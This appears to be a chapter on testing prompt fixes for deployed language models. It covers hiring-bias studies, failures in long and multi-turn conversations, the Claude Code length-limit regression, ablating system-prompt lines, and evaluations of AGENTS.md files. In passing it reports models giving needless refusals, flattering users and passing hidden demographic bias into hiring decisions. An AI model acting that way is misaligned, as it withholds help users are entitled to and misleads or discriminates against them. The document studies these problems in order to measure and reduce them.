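A developer who wants a single wording for all its models should compare the candidates by their weakest result rather than their average. Suppose one wording gains 16 and 12 points on two models but loses 4 on the third, a backup, while another gains 8, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 8 points against 7, but it makes the backup model worse, and customers who reach that model don't benefit from the gains on the other two. Once the developer has used all three models to choose the wording, their results can't be used to estimate how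 it will do on a fourth. For that estimate, the developer can choose the wording on two models and test it on the third, then repeat this with each model left out in turn.

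## Testing the fix in realistic tasks and long conversations

A fix can also fail on the model it was developed for when the rest of the context changes. The shop's test messages are short questions with one policy paragraph attached. A real customer may ask about returns in the fifteenth message of a conversation about a faulty charger, after the harness has added three documents and an order record. The weights and the added sentence haven't changed, but the model's probabilities now depend on thousands of tokens that weren't in the test.

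### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Researchers test a résumé screener for bias by submitting the same résumé several times, changing only details that signal race or gender, and comparing how often each version gets an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with more than 100 real résumés from information technology, using names and pronouns to signal Black or White, male or female candidates.

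Every run included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. A second stressed that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision in either direction and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements. The longest set out principles of equal opportunity in three paragraphs and warned against replacing one bias with another.

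In a simple setting, the models chose Black and White candidates at almost the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the results with Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model chose Black candidates more often.

| Model | Gap in the simple setting (points) | Gap with Meta's text (points) | Candidates accepted, simple → Meta |
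| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% → 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% → 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% → 68% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% → 59% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% → 49% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% → 40% |

The largest gap with a single instruction was 15 points. Every clear bias favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, although two of the four instructions explicitly ruled out such preferences. The gender gaps were generally smaller, but GPT-4o favoured women by almost 4 points even in the simple setting.

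Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text were causing the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted those passages for the three commercial models. Leaving out names would not have solved the problem either. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral favoured anonymous résumés that mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college over those that mentioned one at a mainly White college, by an average of 7.6 points.

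The effect of one detail also depended on the others. When GPT-4o and Gemini gave a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gap with Meta's text fell to about 4 points for GPT-4o and nearly zero for Gemini. Karvonen and Marks say this removed the bias, which describes Gemini's result more accurately than GPT-4o's. They then added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the gaps rose to about 5 points for GPT-4o and 7 for Gemini. A developer who tested only the company text with written reasoning would have missed Gemini's bias.

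Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic details, and again found none. In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and called her government experience transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

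The study has no runs without an anti-bias instruction, so it shows that bias remained with the instructions in place, but not whether they reduced it, increased it or had no effect. The error bars on the averages are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the results for the four instructions were independent, although all four were tested on the same résumés.

The last column of the table may partly explain the contrast between the settings. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are borderline, so a slight preference rarely changes a decision. The two models that still accepted at least 80% of candidates with Meta's text had the smallest gaps. The simple setting may therefore have hidden some existing bias. Acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation, because Claude had a gap of 0.5 points at 79% acceptance with one instruction in the simple setting,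 but 7.5 points at 82% with another instruction and Meta's text. Either way, a test of a hiring fix needs plenty of borderline candidates.

### Editing activations instead of the prompt

As an alternative, Karvonen and Marks edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a token. They averaged the activations for texts with Black and with White candidates, taken from a separate set of generated scenarios. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u associated with race. During use, software shifts each activation v along that direction to the midpoint b between the groups:

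v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

v·u is the position of v along u. A second direction does the same for gender. The name is still in the context, but every candidate's activations now have the same value along these two directions.

On the four open models, this edit kept the average gap below 2.5 points and usually below 1, although one gender gap under a single instruction still reached 5.4 points. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points (Mistral) to 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B). It also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit and about 67% of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but equal treatment alone would not raise both groups above 59%, the rate for the group the model had favoured.

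The method requires access to the activations, which commercial model providers generally do not give customers. The study also covers only two racial groups and two genders.

### Instructions that made a model reject everyone

Prompting can fail even when the task has no realistic detail. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models short profiles of job applicants, each listing a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions for the same profile across four racial groups, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. It ranges from 0, when race makes no difference, to 50.

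| Added instruction | Gemma 2B: bias score | Gemma 2B: change in acceptance | LLaMA 3.2 3B: bias score | LLaMA 3.2 3B: change in acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6 | – | 26.8 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | −20 points | 1.8 | +30 points |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | −36 points | 1.3 | +30 points |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 0 | −64 points | 0.6 | +30 points |
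| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | −64 points | 0.7 | +30 points |

Gemma had accepted 64% of applicants, but the last two instructions made it reject everyone. LLaMA instead accepted nearly everyone. Most of these instructions would look like excellent fixes if judged by the bias score alone. A hiring test therefore has to report the acceptance rate alongside the gap, and preferably also whether the model still prefers better-qualified candidates.

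Without an instruction, Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, and LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino ones. The larger models favoured Black candidates, so a developer can't assume which group a model will favour.

Nguyen and Tan also edited activations and reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%, but their edit could fail when they changed the prompt's format. Karvonen and Marks's edit, in contrast, worked across several companies and hiring rules. Activation edits need the same realistic tests as instructions.

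### Hiring decisions by newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of profiles each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, chose White candidates 2.1 points more often. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black candidates by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear racial gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026), also showed no clear gender gap.

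Gao and colleagues didn't retest the fix, because their prompts contained no anti-bias instruction. The prompts named the company, job title and location but didn't describe the company's culture. The small gaps they found are compatible with the near-zero results in the simple setting of Karvonen and Marks, who had about 220 pairs per instruction. If decisions differ in 5% of pairs, a 95% interval from that many pairs extends about 3 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish most of Gao and colleagues' gaps from zero. A company that screens applicants with GPT-5.4-mini would still need to test it with the company's own text and hiring rules, since the models in the earlier study also looked nearly neutral until researchers added such details.

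### How long contexts go wrong

Context also changes as a conversation or an agent's task gets longer. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (Breunig, 2025) sorts the resulting failures into four kinds.

Poisoning occurs when an error enters the context and the model keeps building on it. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing a Pokémon game. A guard wants lemonade in the original game but tea in a later remake, and the model spent many hours looking for tea.

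Distraction occurs when a long history outweighs what the model learned in training. The Pokémon agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens.

Confusion comes from unnecessary material in the context. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on a query when its context described 46 tools but succeeded when it described 19, although both contexts were well within the model's length limit.

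Clash occurs when parts of the context contradict each other, for example when a model answers too early and its wrong answer stays in the conversation with the facts that refute it.

These are mostly single observations, and the categories overlap. The evidence for the effect of length is broader. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving selected documents, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The models are also no longer current.

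### How a long context weakens an instruction

Long contexts can weaken a fix by diluting it. A 25-token sentence makes up 5% of a 500-token request but 0.05% of a 50,000-token one. The share alone doesn't determine the effect, but Breunig cites a study by the software company Databricks in which models given long contexts often summarised the material and ignored the instructions. The shop's developer can test for dilution by adding harmless text, such as an earlier conversation about delivery times, and checking whether the sentence helps less.

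Search results and the assistant's own earlier replies can also contradict the fix. The search may return last year's policy, which allowed 60 days, along with the current one. If the assistant wrongly confirmed 60 days in its second reply, that confirmation stays in the context, and a model that tends to stay consistent with the conversation will probably repeat it.

Finally, the instruction may disappear. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary. The system prompt normally survives because the harness sends it again each time, but a reminder inserted halfway through or a correction from the customer may not. A summary can also turn "the customer believes he has 60 days" into "return period: 60 days", so the context now contains a false claim that looks like a record. Bugs in the harness can also delete text. A bug in Claude Code, for example,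 erased the model's earlier reasoning. The developer should inspect the assembled request just after a summary, and run the same test cases before and after it.

### One request spread over several messages

Users often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts performance by giving 15 models the same requests in three forms. The first was the original request in one message, and the second was one message listing the same information in pieces. In the third, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For the shop, the pieces could be "Can I return my headphones?", "I bought them five weeks ago" and "They were faulty when they arrived".

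The study covered 600 requests from six tasks, including programming, mathematics and summarising documents, and ran each request ten times per model in each form. When the request was given as a list, models kept 95% of their original score on average, so the rewording did little harm. When each piece came in a separate message, they lost 39%. OpenAI's o3 kept 98% of its original score with the list and 64% with separate messages. Breunig mistakes these two percentages for the scores themselves in a 2025 essay.

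Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th) on the same request. Good runs scored 16% lower with separate messages, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often proposed a full solution before they had all the information, made assumptions about the rest, and then relied on their own early answers.

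Laban and Hayashi tried two remedies on four of the tasks. In the first, a final message repeated everything the user had said. In the second, every message repeated all the earlier ones. These are the average scores:

| Form of the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
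| One piece per message, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss, but a harness has no way to identify the last message in advance. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message is practical and recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Both remedies left the model's earlier wrong answers in the context, which may be why they fell well short of a single complete message and why Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation with everything in one request.

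Lowering the temperature helped even less. For GPT-4o, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the request came in one message. When the request was split across several messages, the gap only fell from 41.0 to 31.8, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the gap with split requests did not fall at all.

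The loss appeared even when a request was spread over only two messages. It did not appear in translation, where the models could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones. A multi-turn test therefore needs cases where a later message changes the right answer. In the shop, for example, "They were faulty when they arrived" may change it.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models have the necessary ability but misread what users intend, and they report a method that significantly reduces the loss. Laban and Hayashi deliberately gave the models no advice about such conversations, so their results don't show how much an instruction such as "ask before you assume" would help.

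### Multi-turn results from 2026

The problem persists in newer models, though to different degrees. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same three forms to test ten models with document retrieval on 750 questions that require several facts. Scores fell by an average of 11.7% when the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores with and without the split but still lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, but its results varied nearly twice as much between runs.

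These losses are smaller than the 39% from 2025, but the tasks are too different for this to show progress. The scoring also favoured conversations, because it counted the best of several attempts at an answer.

The study helps show where a fix based on retrieved evidence can fail. For some search methods, most of the loss came from rewording the question, which led the search to different documents. But even when the search found all the supporting passages for both forms, the split form scored 11.6 points lower. In the shop, the assistant could have the right policy paragraph in its context and still fail to combine it with what the customer said three messages earlier.

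Repeating the earlier messages worked better here than in the 2025 study, but only with some search methods. It could close the gap completely when a model first extracted names or keywords from the query, but only partly with other methods. How well repetition works therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real series of questions from patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some or all of this drop may have occurred because follow-up questions are harder than opening ones. Matched single-message versions of the questions, like those in the other two studies, would separate that difficulty from the effect of the conversation.

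*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that checks replies for undesirable behaviour towards users, provides the most relevant results on flattery. It tested 16 models on real conversations, and 15 of them on opening messages as well. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in conversations, mainly because they more often flattered the user or wrote as if they were human. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped only from fourth to fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the conversations, so its own tendencies may have affected the ranking. Still, a developer who tests an anti-flattery instruction only on opening messages could easily miss a model's worst replies.

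Every model tested in both settings failed at least one check in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages. This is partly because a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of a false confirmation, a conversation with ten replies has an 18% chance of at least one. The developer should report the failure rate per reply and per conversation, because the shop pays for each false promise and customers judge the whole conversation.

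### Building a test set from conditions of use

The shop's developer can start with a random sample of complete requests from the harness's logs, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and conversation history, because most of what can weaken the fix is outside the customer's last message. Someone then has to replace personal details with invented ones of the same kind and record the correct answer for each case.

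A random sample contains few examples of rare situations. If 4% of conversations involve a misstated policy, a sample of 300 contains about 12 of them. The developer can sample more of these conversations, then weight their results by the 4% share when estimating the effect on all conversations. A system that is not yet in use has no real conversations to sample, so staff have to play customers, and the developer should replace their messages with real ones soon after launch.

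The sample also shows which features vary in use. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

| Feature | Original test | Variant found in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | None | 20 earlier messages on another subject |
| Retrieved documents | The current policy | The current policy and last year's |
| Customer's information | One message | Spread over three messages |
| Earlier replies | None | One that confirmed the wrong period |
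| Older messages | In full | Replaced by a summary |

A developer can run the cases with a history as replays or as simulations. In a replay, as in *EUDAIMONIA*, the model receives a recorded conversation and writes the next reply. This takes little compute and gives both versions of the prompt identical histories. But the recorded replies come from a system without the fix, so they may contain errors that the fix would have prevented. In a simulation, a second model plays the customer and the conversation develops freely, so the assistant's own errors can build up. Simulated customers can also make mistakes. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the automatic scoring in less than 5% of them. A developer can use replays to compare wordings and a smaller number of simulations to check the final one.

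The next step is to change one feature at a time and run each variant with and without the fix. This shows which features reduce the gain, but it can't show how they combine. Suppose the sentence has these effects, in invented figures:

| Fewer false confirmations, in points | Current policy only | Current and old policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No history | 11 | 8 |
| 20 earlier messages | 9 | 1 |

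A long history alone reduces the fix's gain by 2 points, and the old policy alone reduces it by 3. With both, the gain is only 1 point, not the 6 a developer might expect from adding the two reductions. Bias also returned when a strict hiring rule followed the company text, which shows that such combinations matter in practice.

Five features with two settings each give 32 combinations, too many for most budgets. A balanced selection of eight can cover every pair of settings from different features equally often. The developer should also include the combination that is most common in the logs and the one that would do the most damage if the fix failed.

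Measuring how features interact takes a lot of data. If each of the four gains in the table has a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the earlier example with 200 pairs, and the estimates are independent, the 5-point shortfall has a standard error of 5.6 points. It is usually more practical to set a minimum gain for each important combination and include enough cases to check it. An overall average would hide the low gain in the worst combination. If that combination occurred in 5% of conversations and the gain were 11 points in all the others, the average gain would be 10.5 points.

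Testers should set some domains aside until the wording is final. The shop could develop the sentence on headphones, phones and laptops, and keep gift cards and repairs for the final test. An employer could develop an instruction on résumés for technical jobs, then test it on résumés for nursing and accounting jobs, with department descriptions not used in writing it. Two unseen domains are too few to estimate how the fix will do in others, however many cases each contains. But a failure in either is a good reason to limit the claim to the domains where the fix worked.

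## Finding side effects and interactions with other instructions

A fix can reduce its target behaviour in every model and setting a developer tests and still make the system worse at something else. Two sentences in the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code had this effect in April 2026.

### A length limit in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length made it smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic reduced the wordiness partly through training and partly through the system prompt. One instruction added to the prompt was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, "unless the task requires more detail".

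Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the new line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It was already investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality. As part of that investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

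The first tests probably missed the harm for several reasons. The first set of evaluations was narrower, and evaluations can only reveal losses on the kinds of task they contain. The loss was also small. If 3% means 3 points, detecting it takes about 860 pairs of results under the assumptions of the earlier worked example. Anthropic also says the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test of the line with a different version of the prompt might have shown no harm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the exact public build.

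The evidence against the line is weaker than its quick withdrawal suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks the affected one contained, and the more evaluations it ran, the more likely one score was to drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same drop, though both were presumably tested on the same tasks. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, because wordy answers are a smaller problem for a programming agent than worse code.

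Anthropic doesn't explain how a length limit could make code worse. Plausibly, the text between tool calls stays in the context and serves as working notes, so limiting it to 25 words leaves the model with less information to use in later steps.

Anthropic wrote the line while preparing for Opus 4.7, but also applied its limit to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Such a limit can affect some models much more than others. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' answers by 15%.

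Two other changes made the cause harder to find:

| Change | In effect | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten delays | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

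The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit followed six days after the second ended. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Users of Opus 4.7 had no earlier period for comparison, because the model and the length limit arrived in Claude Code on the same day.

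Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue removing lines to measure their effects, and restrict model-specific changes to the model they target. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout is most informative if the company chooses at random which users get the change first. The remaining users then form a comparison group, and other changes made at the same time affect both groups equally.

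InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after 20 April. The user wrote a workaround that improved the output, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five suspected causes at once, and InfoQ gives no measurements, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the length limit.

### Removing one line at a time

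An ablation runs the same cases with the complete context and with one part removed. For a 20-line system prompt, the shop's developer would need to test the complete prompt and 20 versions that each leave out a different line.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested 18 rules for Claude Code running Opus 4.6 by removing them one at a time. They used 35 software issues that the agent solved on some attempts but not others, because a rule can hardly change the result on issues that the agent always or never solves. With all 18 rules, the agent solved 65.7%. Removing a rule lowered the score by more than 5 points in three cases and raised it by more than 5 in four. Removing any of the other 11 changed it by 5 points or less.

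On 35 issues, a net change of two exceeds the 5-point threshold, so several of the "helpful" and "harmful" labels may be due to chance. Removing the rule "do not refactor unrelated code" had the largest effect, lowering the score by 20 points, or seven issues, but even this result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. All three helpful rules were prohibitions, and all four harmful ones were positive instructions, such as following the code style. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, and it is no longer significant if the threshold is 10 points instead of 5. This evidence is too weak to justify rewriting a whole prompt as prohibitions.

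The effects of single removals can't simply be added up. *PRIME* (2026) describes a prompt for algorithmic problems with four parts: worked examples, a list of constraints, a procedure for checking the answer, and a required format. The table compares the sum of the losses from removing each part alone with the loss from removing all four together, in points of accuracy:

| Model size (parameters) | Sum of four single removals | All four removed together |
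| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| 30 billion | 31.6 | 49.1 |
| 120 billion | 15.7 | 38.6 |

For the smallest model, the performance drop from removing all the parts at once nearly equals the sum of the drops from removing each part alone. For the largest, it is more than twice that sum, probably because the remaining parts make up for the missing one when only one is removed. *PRIME* attributes the prompt's success to synergy between its parts, but the results for the two larger models are more consistent with parts that overlap in what they do.

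This matters when a developer uses ablation to shorten a prompt. On the largest model, removing the examples, the constraints or the format alone lowers the score by 2.3, 4.6 and 0.7 points respectively. A developer who accepts these losses and deletes all three might expect to lose 7.6 points but lose far more, so the shortened prompt needs its own test.

Adding parts of a prompt one at a time can also give different results from removing them. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) built up a seven-part prompt for a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two of the parts lowered accuracy when added, yet removing any single part from the finished prompt also lowered it. For a deployed system, the relevant comparison starts from the complete prompt, because that is what users get.

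### Two harmless lines that do harm together

Suppose the shop's system prompt already limits replies to 40 words, and the developer adds the sentence telling the assistant to correct the customer and quote the policy. The quotation uses up most of the 40 words, so the assistant often leaves out what the customer needs to do next. In invented figures, these are the shares of replies that fully answer the question:

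| | No length limit | Limit of 40 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the correction sentence | 70% | 69% |
| With the correction sentence | 70% | 58% |

By itself, the correction sentence costs nothing and the limit costs 1 point. If their effects simply added up, the prompt with both would score 69%, but it scores 58%. The usual measure of an interaction is this shortfall, for which *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation software, gives the formula:

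interaction = M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀ = 58 − 70 − 69 + 70 = −11 points

M₁₁ is the score with both lines, M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the scores with only one of them, and M₀₀ is the score with neither.

A developer who runs an ablation from the complete prompt would detect the harm but could misjudge its cause. Removing the correction sentence gains 11 points and removing the word limit gains 12, so each line looks harmful by itself. The full table shows that the developer can keep either one, or keep both and exempt quotations from the word count.

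Removing one line at a time makes duplicate lines look useless. If two lines both tell the assistant to check the order before promising a refund, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both could bring back the fault they prevent.

A prompt with 22 lines has 231 pairs of lines, too many to test each in its own experiment. A covering array is a small set of prompt versions in which every pair of lines occurs in all four combinations: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither. Eight versions are enough for 22 lines. But each version contains many pairs, so a low score doesn't identify which pair is responsible, and the developer must then test the likely pairs separately.

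*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) used covering arrays to test Claude Code's system prompt, which Anthropic later cut by more than 80%. The version tested had 56 blocks, 22 of which could be removed without breaking the tools or the security rules. Mason wrote one test for each of those 22 blocks and ran the tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring adherence from 0 to 1.

With the English prompt, removing any of the 22 blocks lowered average adherence. Removing the block against giving time estimates lowered it the most, by 0.14. Completely failing one of the 22 tests would lower the average by less than 0.05, so adherence to other instructions must have fallen too. With a Spanish translation of the prompt, removing that block raised adherence by 0.08, and removing most of the others also raised it.

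Mason concludes that the instructions support each other in English and compete in Spanish. The evidence for competition is weak, because removing pairs of blocks from the Spanish prompt changed adherence by only 0.01 on average. Mason also ran each test only three times and, for some tests, had the model grade its own output. Still, the difference between the languages is a good reason to repeat an ablation after translating a prompt.

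Reading the prompt is an easier way to find suspicious pairs of instructions. In *Arbiter* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same prompt, Mason found 21 places where instructions might interfere with each other, including four direct contradictions. For example, the prompt told the model to always use a to-do list tool, but never to use it while saving changes to the code.

Some contradictions between instructions have no measurable effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with an instruction in the main file to start every function with a fixed comment. In some sessions, a second file contained an instruction not to put such comments inside functions. The contradiction made no detectable difference, and the results were 10 to 20 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The instruction to add the comment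 was deliberately trivial, though, and more difficult instructions may be easier to disrupt.

### Added context that costs more without helping

A fix can also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, even when the model follows the developer's wording exactly. The best evidence comes from AGENTS.md files, in which software projects give programming agents standing instructions such as test commands, coding conventions and an overview of the code. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

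*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on four agents. The researchers, mainly from ETH Zurich, published the first version in February. They compared results with no file, with a model-generated file and, where available, with the project developers' own file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

| Tasks | File | Change in success | Change in cost |
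| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 from popular projects | Generated | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| 138 from less-known projects | Generated | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| The same 138 | Written by developers | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | +19% |

The paper gives 19% as the maximum cost increase for files written by developers, but the costs it lists show that 19% is the average and that GPT-5.2's cost rose by about 42%.

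The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. A developer who checked only whether the agents followed the instructions would have concluded that the files worked.

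Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that context files don't improve performance, but the developers' own files could still help slightly. A p-value of 0.21 for a 2.4% gain implies a confidence interval from roughly −1% to 6%. The study covers only Python, with one run per task and setting. Passing tests is also a narrow measure of success, since a file that gets an agent to follow a project's naming conventions can be useful without changing any test result. McMillan cites the study as finding that context files tend to reduce success, which is a stronger claim than the current version's conclusion of no significant change.

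An ablation from July 2026 covers two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave them no context file, the full AGENTS.md in every request, or a set of topic files to consult when needed. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 288 scored runs:

| Context | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
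| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files on request | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant, but the experiment was far too small to rule out a useful effect. According to Khatri's simulations, it would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The summary nevertheless puts any effect below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Those limits look narrow mainly because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, and Khatri does not present them as reliable proof of equivalence.

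In Khatri's own simulation, going from three runs per task to ten raises the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%, which contradicts the paper's claim that more runs barely help.

Which tasks were borderline depended on the agent. Of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six gave mixed results for exactly one agent. Borderline tasks chosen using one model may therefore be mostly tasks that another model always passes or always fails, and a fix can't show any effect on those.

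Khatri examined several failures in which the code nearly passed, and found that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than facts about the project. In one exploratory result, context did save time. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session with the file and 3.7 times without it, and average working time was about 23% lower with the file.

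### Studies that found a benefit

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found savings. On 124 small changes from ten projects, Codex's median working time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds with an AGENTS.md file, and its median output fell by 16.6%, while median input tokens rose by 3.4%. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 outputs to check that the agent had produced substantial changes, which is weak evidence for their claim that task completion was comparable with and without the file.

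This result conflicts with the higher costs in the ETH Zurich study. Khatri suggests that the two studies used different families of agents, but both included Codex. The studies also differed in task size, file selection and how they measured cost, and any of these could explain the conflict.

In a larger experiment on 58 software issues, Zhang and colleagues report that seven kinds of rule file raised Claude Code's success rate from 50% to between 57% and 64%. Rules drawn at random from other projects did as well as carefully chosen ones. No single comparison was significant, so they rely on all seven being better than the baseline. But they compared all seven with the same set of baseline runs, and if those runs did unusually badly by chance, every file would look helpful. In their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same issues without any rules, and most of the benefit disappears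 when the rule files are compared with that result.

The evidence is stronger for skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), carefully chosen skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 points across 18 combinations of model and harness, with a smallest gain of 4.1 points and no material increase in time. *SoK* (2026) cites results from the same benchmark showing that focused skills improved performance by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation reduced it by 2.9. The gains also depend on the agent having the right skill available. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell when researchers added distracting skills, and fell further when the agent had to search for skills itself.

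The content of general rules may also matter. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's pass rate on one benchmark rose from 0.31 with rules written by hand to 0.46 with automatically tuned rules, which also used nearly 40% fewer tokens. The method's inventors ran this test themselves, and it doesn't show how either set of rules compares with having no rules.

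*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the effects of instruction files as mixed. One explanation that fits most of these results is that added context helps when it contains something the agent needs and can't easily find, such as a procedure or a warning about a slow test suite. An overview of code the agent can read for itself mostly adds work.

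### What to measure for any fix

The measures below apply to any fix. The shop's developer should choose the few that matter most, set a non-inferiority margin for each before the test, and compare results with and without the correction sentence.

| Side effect | What to count | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower task quality | Tasks with a correct final result | Replies that fully answer the question |
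| Needless refusals | Legitimate requests that get no answer | "Please contact support" when the policy has the answer |
| Overcorrection | The opposite error | Corrections of customers who are right |
| Cost | All tokens used until the task is done | Tokens per conversation, including follow-up questions |
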